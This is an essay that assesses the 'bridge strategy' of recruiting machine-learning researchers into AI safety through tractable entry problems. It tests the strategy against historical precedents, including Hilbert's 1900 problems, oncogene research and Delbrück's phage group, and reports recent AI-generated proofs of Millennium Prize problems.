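# Recruiting scientists into a new field through tractable problems: historical precedents for the bridge strategy in AI safety

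## What the bridge strategy is and how to judge it

The bridge strategy is a way of recruiting scientists into a young field. Recruiters offer researchers in an established field (the parent discipline) an entry problem, called a "bridge problem" in AI safety, that they can already solve and get credit for. The recruiters hope that some of the people who take it up will go on to the target question, the harder one they wanted studied all along.

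The idea is older than computers. Hilbert's 1900 list of problems led mathematicians to work on them for decades, and in the 1940s a number of physicists entered biology by studying viruses that infect bacteria. The idea's recent advocates work in AI safety, which aims to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Their target question is alignment, the problem of building AI that reliably aims at what its designers intended, even once it is much more capable than they are. That definition comes from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of this work now called Coefficient Giving. Their parent discipline is machine learning, the branch of computer science that builds systems which learn from data.

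### The argument in AI safety

The argument appears in pieces across several documents. Put together, it has four premises:

1. AI safety has far fewer researchers than it needs.
2. Machine-learning researchers choose problems on which they can measure progress and publish.
3. Some problems of that kind share a mechanism with the target question.
4. People who work on those problems will move on to the target question.

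Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, has stated the first premise most bluntly. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), which he wrote with Nicholas Carlini and two others for other machine-learning researchers, presents four safety problems as ready for research. Commenting on the paper in the Alignment Newsletter, he said that the problems needed thousands of researchers and that over a third of the machine-learning community should work on safety. The discussion therefore had to move outside the small effective altruism community, a philanthropic movement where much of it was then taking place.

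The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics* argues for the second premise. It starts from the claim that metrics drive machine learning, so anyone who wants to popularise a subfield should build a benchmark for it, meaning a shared dataset or task with a fixed score on which researchers rank their methods. An inducement prize, which promises money or honour in advance to whoever first meets a stated goal, has a similar appeal. The Center adds that a benchmark's success depends on many factors that multiply together, including ease of use, cost, tractability and connection with a real problem. Only the connection with a real problem bears on the third premise, and busy researchers probably check it least.

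Adversarial examples illustrate the third premise. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a machine-learning model misjudges it. For example, an attacker with access to the workings of a network that sorts photographs can calculate whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the network's error, then shift all the pixels slightly in the harmful direction. The network then labels a dog as an ostrich, although a person still sees a dog. Given an image *x* with the correct label *y*, the attacker looks for a change *δ* that makes the error *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) as large as possible while changing no pixel by more than a small limit *ε*. When *ε* and the set of test images are fixed, the share of images that the network still labels correctly under attack is a score that others can try to beat. This work is part of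 the study of robustness, a model's ability to keep performing well on altered, unusual or hostile inputs. *Unsolved ML safety problems* (Hendrycks, 2021) describes the aim of robustness research as making systems less vulnerable to extreme hazards and adversarial threats.

The network has learned a rule that matches its designers' intention on ordinary photographs but departs from it when someone searches for inputs where the two differ. The supposed link with alignment is that a far more capable system with a slightly wrong objective might fail in the same way, except that the system itself would search for such cases. It is debatable whether the two failures share a mechanism or only resemble each other. Open Philanthropy recommended $1.43 million over three years for Aleksander Madry's research on adversarial robustness at MIT, "as a means to improve AI safety". That rationale depends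 only on the third premise. If work on the entry problem is already work on part of the target question, it has some value even if nobody moves on from the entry problem.

Recruitment also depends on the fourth premise, which the documents describe more vaguely. Hendrycks wrote in the Alignment Newsletter about suggesting problems that "progressively build the community" and let support for safety grow organically. This could mean that individual researchers will switch to alignment, or that researchers used to seeing robustness papers will be more accepting of those who study alignment. Both are possible, but they require different evidence.

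In a later series of posts, Hendrycks explained that *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* was written for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk, the danger that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Scientists recruited through such a paper may not learn what the recruiters most wanted studied.

The second and fourth premises are also in tension. If researchers pick problems because they can measure progress and publish, they should stay on the entry problem for the same reasons, since both are harder to do on the target question. The argument therefore holds only if the recruits come to care about different things or the target question becomes easier to work on.

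### What makes a problem doable

The sociologist Joan Fujimura studied how scientists weigh such choices by interviewing and observing American cancer researchers until 1986. In a 1987 article, she argued that a problem is "doable" when three levels of work align: the experiment, the laboratory, and the wider social world of funders, colleagues and employers. A year later, in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*, she restated this as three conditions: scientists can investigate the question with existing techniques, their laboratories already have the people and equipment or can bring them in fairly easily, and the results will satisfy an audience that matters.

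Her example is the rush into research on oncogenes, cancer genes that can arise from certain normal cellular genes. One senior investigator, who had been studying how radiation transforms cells in culture, sent his graduate student to a nearby laboratory to learn recombinant DNA techniques, which are used to cut and rejoin DNA. The student could then test whether radiation mutates or moves the precursors of oncogenes, and whether radiation damage makes it easier for a viral oncogene to enter the cell's genome.

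All three levels lined up. At the level of the experiment, a manual of 1982 gave the procedures as recipes, and a non-profit supplier sent out DNA probes for the cost of maintenance and shipping. The laboratory had to retrain one student. As for the wider world, the US National Institutes of Health went from 54 oncogene projects worth $5.5 million in 1983 to 648 worth $103.2 million in 1987. (The agency created the category only in 1983, so some of that rise may be relabelling.)

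Fujimura's findings about motives are a problem for the bridge argument. She concluded that many new investigators joined without regard to whether the work would yield cures for cancer. A student who had moved from immunology recalled his professor advising him to go for it because the funding was there, and he could change later if the work turned out not to matter. An older researcher complained that young scientists avoid the fundamental problems because those are too hard to yield the quick preliminary data they need to win a first grant. This is how goal displacement happens, with the entry problem becoming the goal and people dropping the target question without deciding against it.

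Oncogene researchers could accept that, because they wanted people to study oncogenes and people did. Recruiters who want people to move on to a further question are in a harder position. They need a doable problem to bring people in, and then they need the target question to become doable too, or the recruits can't move on to it.

### What a movement needs in order to recruit

Fujimura explains why a particular laboratory takes up new work. Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, ask when a movement succeeds, drawing on both failed and successful ones. They define a movement as an organised push for a new research programme against resistance from other scholars. They offer four propositions. A movement is more likely to arise when high-status scholars are unhappy with their field's direction. It is more likely to succeed when it has access to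 resources such as funding, jobs and prestige, and when its members have places to meet potential recruits over a long period. Its members must also describe their ideas in terms that connect with potential recruits' existing concerns.

The third of these is most directly about recruitment. Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), a blog post on the theory, gives the article's examples of such places: laboratories, conferences, research retreats and academic departments. An advocate with a position in one of them can win over the people who pass through. A benchmark that anyone can download does not provide this contact, because somebody can work on it for years without meeting anyone who cares about the target question.

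In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, an interview by Luke Muehlhauser (2014) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, Frickel said the belief that the best new ideas drive science is largely mistaken. He argued that ideas succeed when their champions build networks and alliances for them.

A movement's core practices are also, by definition, contentious in its field, which is a problem for the bridge strategy because an entry problem attracts researchers by being uncontentious. A researcher who publishes a better defence against adversarial examples is doing ordinary machine learning and has not joined a movement. Recruiters must eventually bring up the contentious practices, but an entry problem lets them put that off indefinitely.

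Understanding Society doubts that the four propositions amount to a general theory, because they are generalisations about helpful conditions, with little on how particular institutions and networks produced a particular change. This criticism seems fair. The propositions are more useful as a checklist of what to look for in a historical case than for predicting its outcome.

### Four tests

"Did it work?" can mean at least four things, and accounts of successful fields tend to run them together.

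| Test | Question | Where to look |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entry | Did outsiders come? | First papers on the entry problem by people from the parent discipline |
| Retention | Did they stay? | Whether the same people still work on it years later |
| Carry-over | Did they move on from the entry problem to the target question? | The same people's later work |
| Agenda change | Did the parent discipline shift lastingly towards the target question? | What it publishes, teaches, funds and hires for |

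The last test is whether institutions change, so a burst of papers is not enough. Fujimura's oncogene case illustrates the scale involved. The Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center, the oldest and largest American centre devoted to cancer, moved from immunology to molecular biology under a new head, who replaced the old leadership with molecular biologists. The director of the National Cancer Institute expected no budget increases and said that some other work would obviously have to go.

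An invented example shows how a bridge strategy can pass some tests and fail others. Suppose a discipline publishes 20,000 papers a year, 100 of them on the target question. Recruiters release a benchmark for an entry problem. Within five years 600 researchers from the discipline have published on it, and after ten years 450 of them still do. The entry problem has therefore attracted outsiders and kept three in four of them. But only six of the 600 have ever published on the target question, a carry-over of one per cent. Meanwhile the discipline has grown to 26,000 papers a year and the target question to 130, so the question's share is still 0.5 per cent. No department advertises a post on the target question. The recruiters could truthfully report hundreds of new researchers and a 30 per cent rise in papers on the target question, even though they had changed almost nothing.

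A discipline's agenda can also change without any carry-over, as happened in American medical ethics.

### What a funder's review of field growth found

Three years after his interview with Frickel, Muehlhauser reviewed the history of several young fields in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017). He wrote it for Open Philanthropy, which wanted lessons for its grants on AI risk. His announcement of the review, *New Report on Early Field Growth* (2017), lists eight cases. Four are fields of research or technology (bioethics, American geriatrics, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology), and four are political or advocacy movements (animal advocacy, American environmentalism, neoliberalism and the conservative legal movement).

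His first general finding is that funders have already tried most of the obvious methods for building a field, and that these often work. For academic fields, the methods he lists are workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships, research centres and calls for proposals. He doesn't list tractable problems, so the finding isn't direct evidence for the bridge strategy. It does suggest that the strategy has to compete with these methods, since a fellowship, for example, can pay someone to work on the target question from the first day.

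He also found that fields vary hugely in who paid for them, how actively the funders steered, and how much of the growth came from deliberate effort rather than outside events. Bioethics shows how much outside events can matter. From the 1960s on, new procedures such as heart transplants and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment raised questions that American doctors mostly did not want to spend time on. Theologians and philosophers took them up, with foundation money, and were the recognised experts by the time courts and government commissions needed them. Muehlhauser quotes the historian Robert Baker's figures, which show that none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey in 1972 required a course in medical ethics, while 84 per cent of schools did by 1984. This is clearly agenda change, but it happened because outsiders took up questions the profession had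 neglected, not because anyone drew doctors in through an entry problem. Muehlhauser concludes that the funders did the obvious things and "got lucky" in how much came of them.

His claim that such efforts "often work" also needs some discounting. He chose cases partly because they resembled the AI risk field of mid-2016 and partly because helpful sources existed, and historians seldom write about fields that die early. Almost any collection of this kind therefore over-represents famous successes, although his includes cryonics and nanotechnology, and he thinks advocates of both may have stunted their fields' growth. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and the other cases more quickly, and he warns that even his account of bioethics might be substantially wrong.

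Adding more cases of the same sort would not solve this problem. Frickel told Muehlhauser that a case study is designed to describe one instance in detail and does not produce knowledge that generalises. He wanted comparative work, but had not yet found a way to identify movements systematically across disciplines and decades. Studying failed attempts helps somewhat, because if recruiters used the same methods in a field that never grew, those methods cannot be the whole explanation for why other fields did.

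No history can show how a field would have developed if nobody had tried to recruit for it. The same problem applies to individuals. The six researchers who moved on in the invented discipline may have cared about the target question from the start, and taken up the entry problem because it was the part they could get funding for.

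## Hilbert's list of problems in mathematics

David Hilbert's 1900 list is probably the best-known attempt to steer a discipline with a set of problems. Hilbert was then the leading mathematician in Germany, and the organisers of the Second International Congress of Mathematicians had invited him to speak in Paris. In December 1899 he asked his friend Hermann Minkowski what to speak about. Minkowski, quoted by the historian Jeremy Gray, advised him to "look into the future" and name the problems that mathematicians should turn to, so that people might still be talking about the speech decades later.

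The lecture itself made little impression. *A Sideways Look at Hilbert's Twenty-three Problems of 1900* (Grattan-Guinness, 2000) reports that Hilbert apparently put off writing it until May or June and so missed the congress programme. He spoke at the Sorbonne on the morning of 8 August 1900, in the section on bibliography and history, and had time for only ten of his twenty-three problems. Charlotte Angas Scott, who reported on the congress for the American Mathematical Society, described "a rather desultory discussion" afterwards. The only comments were Giuseppe Peano's remark that his colleagues had essentially solved the second problem already and Rudolf Mehmke's point about numerical methods. Two weeks later Hilbert wrote to a friend about the congress and did not mention his lecture.

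The printed text did much better. The Göttingen Academy of Sciences published all twenty-three problems in 1900, and a German journal reprinted them the next year with three additions. Léonce Laugel translated them into French for the congress proceedings, and Mary Newson translated them into English for the Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society in 1902. (The main reviewing journal of the time accidentally skipped three of the titles, so its readers learnt of Hilbert's twenty problems.)

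### Problems, programmes and foundations

Grattan-Guinness complains that Hilbert seems not to have thought carefully about what a problem is, and distinguishes problems from research programmes, foundational examinations and algorithms (procedures that settle every case of a question). Several of Hilbert's entries fall into different categories depending on what would count as finishing them.

| Kind | Entry | What would finish it |
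| --- | --- | --- |
| Problem | Third: show that two pyramids of equal volume need not be cuttable into each other | One proof |
| Problem | Seventh: show that certain powers, such as 2 to the power √2, are not roots of any polynomial with whole-number coefficients | One proof for each class of numbers |
| Algorithm | Tenth: find a procedure that decides whether an equation has whole-number solutions | The procedure, or a proof that none exists |
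| Foundational examination | Second: prove the axioms of arithmetic consistent. Sixth: treat physics axiomatically | Agreement that the foundation is secure |
| Research programme | Twenty-third: develop the methods of the calculus of variations further | Nothing |

Some entries combine a specific question with a broader one. In the fifth, on continuous groups of transformations, the broader question is about weakening the assumptions of the specific one. Andrew Gleason, Deane Montgomery and Leo Zippin answered the specific question in 1952. The mathematician Jean-Pierre Serre had badly wanted to solve it himself. Gray quotes him as saying that their solution "all but killed the problem", because he could think of only one further question and saw no application for it.

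Anyone recruiting with a list of problems faces the same trade-off. When a problem is sharply stated, researchers know exactly what will earn them credit, but they may have nothing to do once it is solved. Hilbert's twenty-third problem, the further development of the calculus of variations, offers endless work, but nobody can become famous for solving it. The four safety problems that Hendrycks and his co-authors offered to machine-learning researchers are closer to Hilbert's open-ended programmes, which is one reason researchers in their field also want benchmarks.

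### The third problem

Any polygon can be cut into finitely many pieces and rearranged into any other polygon of the same area. Hilbert asked for a proof that this fails in three dimensions, even for two triangular pyramids with equal base areas and heights.

Max Dehn, one of his students, published a solution almost at once. He found a quantity that cutting cannot change. In modern notation, choose a function *f* on angles such that *f*(*α* + *β*) = *f*(*α*) + *f*(*β*) and *f*(π) = 0. For a solid *P*, multiply the length *ℓ* of each edge by *f*(*θ*), where *θ* is the angle between the two faces that meet there, and add up the results:

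*D*(*P*) = Σ *ℓ* · *f*(*θ*)

A cut that meets an existing edge splits the edge's length or angle, and the parts add up to the old value. A cut also creates new edges, but the angles around each new edge add up to π or 2π, so they contribute nothing to *D*. Two solids that can be cut into each other must therefore have the same *D* for every choice of *f*. A cube has *D* = 0 because its angles are all π/2. A regular tetrahedron's angle is not a rational multiple of π, so some *f* gives it a nonzero *D*, and it can't be cut up into a cube. *D* also differs for some pairs of pyramids of the kind Hilbert asked about, so they can't be cut into each other either.

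The problem was easier than Hilbert realised. Scientific American's *Hilbert Walked so the Clay Mathematics Institute Could Run* notes that somebody had solved it before he stated it but had not published the solution. The problem attracted Dehn, a young man already working with Hilbert, who later made his name in topology and the theory of infinite groups. Only a small specialty grew up around the question. Jean-Pierre Sydler proved the converse only in 1965, showing that solids with equal volumes and equal values of *D* can always be cut up and reassembled into each other.

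### The second problem

The second problem asked for a proof that the axioms of arithmetic never lead to a contradiction. Hilbert spent much of his later career on it. In 1917 he argued that mathematicians would first have to axiomatise logic. By 1922, in a dispute with L. E. J. Brouwer, who doubted that people could reason reliably about infinite sets, he had separated mathematics from "meta-mathematics". He treated mathematics as a stock of formulae derived by fixed rules, and meta-mathematics as reasoning about those formulae. A consistency proof would show, by elementary reasoning that even Brouwer accepted, that no derivation ends in a formula such as 0 = 1. Hilbert called this project proof theory, and his assistants Wilhelm Ackermann and Paul Bernays worked on it with him.

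In September 1930 Hilbert gave a lecture in Königsberg that ended "We must know, we shall know". The day before, in the same city, the logician Kurt Gödel had announced his first incompleteness theorem. Gödel gave every formula and every derivation a number, so that statements about what a system can prove became statements about whole numbers, which the system can itself express. He showed that any consistent system with enough arithmetic, and with axioms that a mechanical procedure can recognise, can neither prove nor disprove some arithmetical statement. Such a system also cannot prove its own consistency, so the elementary reasoning that arithmetic contains cannot show that arithmetic is consistent.

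Gödel wrote that this did not contradict Hilbert's viewpoint, because acceptable methods might exist outside the system. Gray adds that nobody has found methods that everyone must accept and that also yield all of set theory. Mathematicians still disagree about whether the second problem is solved.

Hilbert's second problem, on the consistency of arithmetic, did more to start a new field than any other on the list. Proof theory came directly out of it, and Alan Turing's 1936 work on a related question of Hilbert's, whether a procedure could decide which logical formulae are provable, helped to found the theory of computation. Ackermann, Bernays, Gödel and Turing all trained in mathematics and moved to a part of the discipline that few people had worked in.

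### The tenth problem

The equation *x*² − 2*y*² = 1 has whole-number solutions, such as *x* = 3 and *y* = 2, while *x*² + *y*² = 3 has none. Hilbert asked for a procedure that would decide, in finitely many steps, whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. He worded the problem as if such a procedure existed. To prove that none does, mathematicians first needed an exact definition of a procedure, which Turing and others supplied in 1936, and the rest of the proof took four steps.

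1. Turing's work implied that there are sets of whole numbers that a computer program can list, although no program can decide, for every number, whether it belongs to the set.
2. Around 1950 Martin Davis conjectured that polynomial equations can describe every listable set. For each such set there would be a polynomial *P* such that *n* belongs to the set exactly when *P*(*n*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ) = 0 has a whole-number solution.
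3. In 1961 Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson proved this for equations that may also contain variable exponents, such as 2 to the power *x*. Earlier work by Robinson showed how to remove the exponents, if somebody could find a polynomial equation whose solutions grow roughly exponentially.
4. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich, a 22-year-old in Leningrad, found one, using the Fibonacci numbers.

Hilbert's procedure therefore cannot exist. If it did, one could apply it to the polynomial for one of Turing's undecidable sets and decide whether any given *n* belongs to that set.

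Putnam, who was as much a philosopher as a mathematician, is the closest to an outsider in these three stories. The proof also led to new work combining logic and number theory, as mathematicians asked the same question about the rational numbers and other number systems.

The tidiest of the three problems led to the least new work. The other two rested on expectations that turned out to be wrong, and researchers had to invent new concepts to discover this.

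### Did the list set the century's agenda?

*The Hilbert challenge* (2004), a review in Plus of Gray's book on Hilbert's problems, makes the strong claim that the problems helped to focus "the path of research that would dominate the next hundred years".

There is good evidence that the list influenced what individual mathematicians worked on. Hermann Weyl, Hilbert's best student, later said that anyone who solved one of the problems entered the "honours class" of mathematicians. Gray describes Serge Bernstein travelling from Paris to Göttingen in 1904 to present his solution to the nineteenth problem, and Ludwig Bieberbach taking up the eighteenth for the fame it could bring. The problems still carried prestige in 1966, when Paul Cohen won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, for work that settled the first. Mathematicians in the Soviet Union, where the problems became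 a speciality, published a survey of progress in 1969, and Americans published another in 1976. Gray also credits the list with stimulating algebraic number theory and reopening the study of partial differential equations.

However, much of the century's mathematics developed without Hilbert's list. Grattan-Guinness points out that Hilbert set no problems in matrix theory or mathematical statistics, both of which flourished from the 1920s. Only the sixth problem explicitly concerned applied mathematics, and Hilbert passed over electromagnetism, although it had long been a major area of mathematical research. In his introduction he mentioned Fermat's Last Theorem and the three-body problem, two of the most famous open questions of the day, but he left both off the list. Henri Poincaré, perhaps Hilbert's only equal, never explicitly worked on any of the problems in the remaining twelve years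 of his life.

The list's most awkward omission is functional analysis, which treats collections of functions as sets with their own structure. Hilbert left it out in 1900 but was working intensively on it by 1910. According to Gray, most of his students did not work exclusively on the problems either, and in the early 1900s many chose functional analysis instead. If the list had set the agenda for mathematics, one would expect to see that first among Hilbert and his students in Göttingen.

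Grattan-Guinness includes logic among the branches for which Hilbert stated no problems, because hardly anyone treated it as a branch of mathematics in 1900. But logicians eventually took up the first, second and tenth problems, which helped make logic a branch of mathematics.

Even where the listed areas did flourish, it is hard to separate the list's influence from Hilbert's own. He trained many students, and Göttingen became the leading centre of mathematics in his time there. He had the status, jobs and meeting places that Frickel and Gross consider important for a movement's success. The Riemann hypothesis, part of his eighth problem, had been open since 1859, and number theorists already knew that it mattered. I think the list raised the rewards for certain questions and the wider claim about the century is an exaggeration, but the evidence is not strong enough to be sure of either.

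The list's main limitation as a precedent for the bridge strategy is that almost everyone it attracted was already a mathematician. Hilbert also had no separate target question. He wanted mathematicians to solve the problems he set and to build theory along the way, so nobody had to move on from an entry problem to something less rewarding. His list supports the premise that researchers go where they can earn credit, but it doesn't test whether they would make that move.

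### Later lists

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, announced seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. They include the Riemann hypothesis, which was also on Hilbert's list. Clay was much stricter than Hilbert. It commissioned an official statement of each problem, and its rules require a solution to have been published for two years and generally accepted. Scientific American observes that a prize cannot be offered for an open-ended request such as Hilbert's twenty-third, because someone has to be able to judge when it is finished. The only problem solved in the first quarter-century was the Poincaré conjecture, a question about the shape of three-dimensional spaces. Grigori Perelman, who proved it in 2002 and 2003, refused the money. This one case is little evidence of whether inducement prizes redirect researchers in general.

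In 2007 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, published its own list of 23 mathematical challenges and invited researchers to apply for funding to work on them. A few were well-defined problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, which Hilbert and Clay had also listed. Most were research programmes, and several lay well outside ordinary mathematics, such as a predictive mathematical theory of the brain and the fundamental laws of biology. DARPA's list was closer to a bridge than Hilbert's or Clay's because it pointed mathematicians towards another discipline's questions. But because the challenges came with an offer of funding, a mathematician who moved into biology in response may have been drawn by the grants rather than the problems.

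Mathematicians still claim progress on Hilbert's list. In March 2025 Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma posted a preprint, *Hilbert's sixth problem: derivation of fluid equations via Boltzmann's kinetic theory*. They start from Newton's laws for a large number of tiny colliding spheres, derive Boltzmann's equation for the statistics of a gas, and from that derive the equations of fluid motion. Earlier proofs of the first step worked only for very short times. They did not include a machine-checked proof when they announced the result, so confidence in it depends on specialists reading a long argument. Even if it is entirely correct, it answers one precise question that Hilbert raised under the sixth problem, and his request to axiomatise physics remains open-ended.

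### Lists as tests for AI systems

AI companies now use such lists to test their models. A famous open problem works somewhat like a benchmark, but it has no answer key, and somebody has to check the proof. On 1 September 2026, after rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, OpenAI had an unreleased model attempt all six that remained, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

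A week later the company announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. In the proof, a smooth outside force drives a fluid from rest to infinite speed in finite time. OpenAI also released a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Clay said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and promised an unhurried review, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean code does not match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

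The other claims are at very different stages of checking:

- **Navier–Stokes without an outside force.** Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, a rival AI company, posted a 79-page paper on 20 November. They had not released a data file that one key step needs, so at that point nobody else could check the result fully.
- **Yang–Mills.** This problem asks for a rigorous foundation for the theory behind particle physics. OpenAI claimed a proof in October but is withholding all 1,147 pages while a committee of five physicists reviews them.
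- **The quasi-Riemann hypothesis.** This weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis has an AI proof that human experts have worked through, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).
- **The Riemann hypothesis.** Alpöge released a proof on 20 November that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported in December that no human yet fully understood it and that Clay had not decided whether to award the prize.

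The Riemann proof shows that a solution can leave mathematicians without most of the understanding they hoped to gain from it, at least for now. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that people prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between fields. Hilbert similarly thought that a problem's value depends on what science gains from it. The understanding may still come, since Alpöge expects short versions of the argument to follow and intends to learn and explain it.

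AI could also solve the problems that would otherwise bring people into a field. After OpenAI released more than 700 AI-written papers in October, Buckmaster said they had wiped out whole research programmes and destroyed the careers of early-career mathematicians, according to NDTV's *OpenAI's 377 Math Findings 'Destroyed Careers Of Young Mathematicians'*. He said this within days of the release, while he was in a dispute with OpenAI over credit for the Navier–Stokes work. Still, an entry problem recruits people only while they can expect credit for solving it, and a company with thousands of AI agents may now solve it first.

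## The phage group and the physicists who entered biology

The phage group brought physicists into biology, whereas Hilbert's list moved mathematicians around within their own discipline. The group was a loose circle of scientists, mostly in the United States, who from about 1940 studied bacteriophages (phages), the viruses that infect bacteria. Max Delbrück, a German theoretical physicist, led it, and physicists, chemists, doctors and biologists joined him. Their work helped to found molecular biology, which explains living things through the structure and behaviour of their large molecules. Delbrück, Salvador Luria and Alfred Hershey shared a Nobel Prize in 1969 for their work on phages.

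The group's entry problem was how a single phage becomes a hundred or more inside a bacterium. Delbrück's own target question was whether heredity depends on undiscovered physical laws, and he hoped it did. The recruiting worked very well, even though few of his recruits shared this hope and no such laws were found.

### Why a physicist chose phages

In August 1932 Delbrück went to Copenhagen to hear the physicist Niels Bohr lecture on "Light and Life". Physicists can describe light as waves or as particles, but not as both at once. Bohr called such descriptions complementary and suggested that biology might have them too. An experimenter could find out where an organism's molecules are, or how the living organism behaves, but perhaps never both. Bohr never turned this idea into a research programme (*Mario Ageno and the status of biophysics*), but Delbrück tried to. The lecture confirmed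 Delbrück's decision to turn to biology, according to *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück* (Hayes, 1993), a memoir by a bacterial geneticist who knew him.

Delbrück took a physics job in Berlin, partly to be near an institute for biology, and held private discussions with biologists and other physicists. In 1935 he published a paper on genes with the geneticist Nikolai Timoféeff-Ressovsky and the radiation researcher Karl Zimmer. He proposed that a gene is a molecule whose atoms sit in very stable positions, so only a large burst of energy, such as from radiation, can shift them. This would explain why genes normally stay the same and why mutations are sudden jumps. The paper appeared in an obscure journal and received, in Delbrück's words, "a funeral first class". But Luria, then a young Italian doctor bored with medicine, came across it in Rome a few years later, as Genes to Genomes' *Luria Delbruck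 jackpots and epiphanies* recounts.

The Nazi authorities had meanwhile judged Delbrück politically too immature to teach at a university. In 1937 he accepted a Rockefeller Foundation fellowship to learn the genetics of fruit flies at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). He found the fruit-fly specialists' jargon too hard to master in a reasonable time. After missing a seminar on phages, he went to ask the speaker, the biochemist Emory Ellis, about it.

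Ellis showed Delbrück a dish covered with a film of bacteria. Small clear spots in the film, called plaques, marked where phages had killed the bacteria. A single virus particle had started each plaque, so anyone could count invisible particles by eye. Delbrück later described this as "something like atoms in biology". A phage consists of little more than protein and nucleic acid, and it reproduces in half an hour. The geneticist H. J. Muller had suggested phages as a model of the gene in 1922, but the few people who did good work on them afterwards had died or changed fields. Studying phages was unusually doable for a newcomer with no training in biology or chemistry.

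### The one-step growth experiment

Ellis and Delbrück published their main method in 1939. It measures how long a phage takes to multiply and how many offspring it has.

1. Mix phages with bacteria for a few minutes, so that the phages attach.
2. Dilute the mixture heavily, so that phages released later will rarely meet another bacterium.
3. Every few minutes, spread a sample on a dish of fresh bacteria and count the plaques that form.

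An infected bacterium makes one plaque however many new phages it contains, because they all come out in the same spot. Once it has burst, each of its phages can make its own plaque. The plaque count therefore stays flat for about 20 minutes, climbs steeply as the bacteria burst, and levels off again. If the count goes from 50 to 5,000, the average infected bacterium has released 100 phages.

Delbrück's mathematics made these counts reliable. He worked out formulae for how fast phages attach to bacteria, and used the statistics of random sampling to estimate how many phages fail to make a plaque. He and Ellis also devised a way to study the offspring of one infected bacterium at a time. The electron microscopist Thomas Anderson, who later joined the group, remembered Delbrück's early papers as "a little green island of logic" in a field full of conflicting reports. After a year, Ellis went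 back to studying tumours in mice.

### The fluctuation test

When someone adds phages to a culture of bacteria, the cloudy liquid clears as the bacteria die. Hours later it often turns cloudy again, because a few bacteria survived and multiplied. Their descendants are resistant too, even if they are never exposed to the phages.

Biologists had argued since the 1920s about where this resistance came from. Some thought contact with the virus induced it in a few bacteria, which passed it to their descendants. Others thought random mutations had made a few bacteria resistant before the virus arrived. Nobody could check directly, because the only way to identify a resistant bacterium was to expose it to the virus.

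Luria had fled to the United States by then and was working with Delbrück. His measurements of the proportion of resistant bacteria in his cultures varied widely from one day to the next. In February 1943, at a faculty dance, he watched a colleague lose dimes in a slot machine and then hit the jackpot. He realised that the variation he had been trying to eliminate could settle the argument. Luria did the experiments and Delbrück the theory, and they published the result in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance* (Luria and Delbrück, 1943).

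Suppose an experimenter grows many separate cultures, each from a few hundred bacteria or fewer, and then exposes all of them to the virus. The two hypotheses predict different amounts of variation between cultures.

If contact with phage induces resistance, every bacterium has the same tiny chance of surviving, whatever happens to its relatives. Because survivals are then rare and independent, the number of survivors per culture follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean.

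**If resistance arises by spontaneous mutation**, it runs in families. A bacterium that mutates just before the test leaves one resistant cell, while one that mutated ten generations earlier leaves about a thousand. Early mutations are rare because few bacteria exist at that stage. Most cultures will therefore contain few resistant bacteria or none, and an occasional one will contain a huge number. For *C* cultures that each grow to *N* bacteria, with mutation rate *a*, Luria and Delbrück derived the approximation

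variance / mean ≈ *CaN* / ln(*CaN*)

where *CaN* is the total number of mutations in all the cultures. With 100 mutations in total, the variance should be about 22 times the mean.

They also needed to rule out sloppy counting as the cause of the variation, so they took repeated samples from a single culture as a control.

| What they compared | Mean number of resistant colonies | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
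| Ten samples from one culture | 16.7 | 15 |
| Ten samples from another single culture | 51.4 | 27 |
| Samples from 20 separate cultures | 11.35 | 694 |
| 87 separate cultures, each tested whole | 28.6 | 6,431 |

Samples from separate cultures varied far more than samples from a single culture, which varied about as much as chance predicts. Of the samples from the 20 cultures, eleven had no resistant colonies and one had 107. In the experiment with 87 cultures, the variance was about 225 times the mean.

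The same experiment gave a mutation rate. If cultures have *m* mutations on average, the Poisson distribution predicts that a share *p*₀ = *e*^(−*m*) will have none. Luria and Delbrück found no resistant bacteria in 29 of the 87 cultures, so *p*₀ was 0.33 and *m* was 1.10. Each culture had grown to about 240 million bacteria. Dividing 1.10 by that number, and adjusting for their unit of time, gave 0.32 × 10⁻⁸ mutations per bacterium per division, or roughly one in 300 million.

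A second estimate of the mutation rate, based on the average number of resistant bacteria in the same 87 cultures, was five times as high as the first. The cultures also varied more than even the mutation theory predicted. Luria and Delbrück attributed both discrepancies to an excess of early mutations, perhaps because fast-growing bacteria mutate more often. The experiment was therefore much stronger evidence against induced resistance than for every detail of their model. They claimed proof only for the virus and bacterium they had tested.

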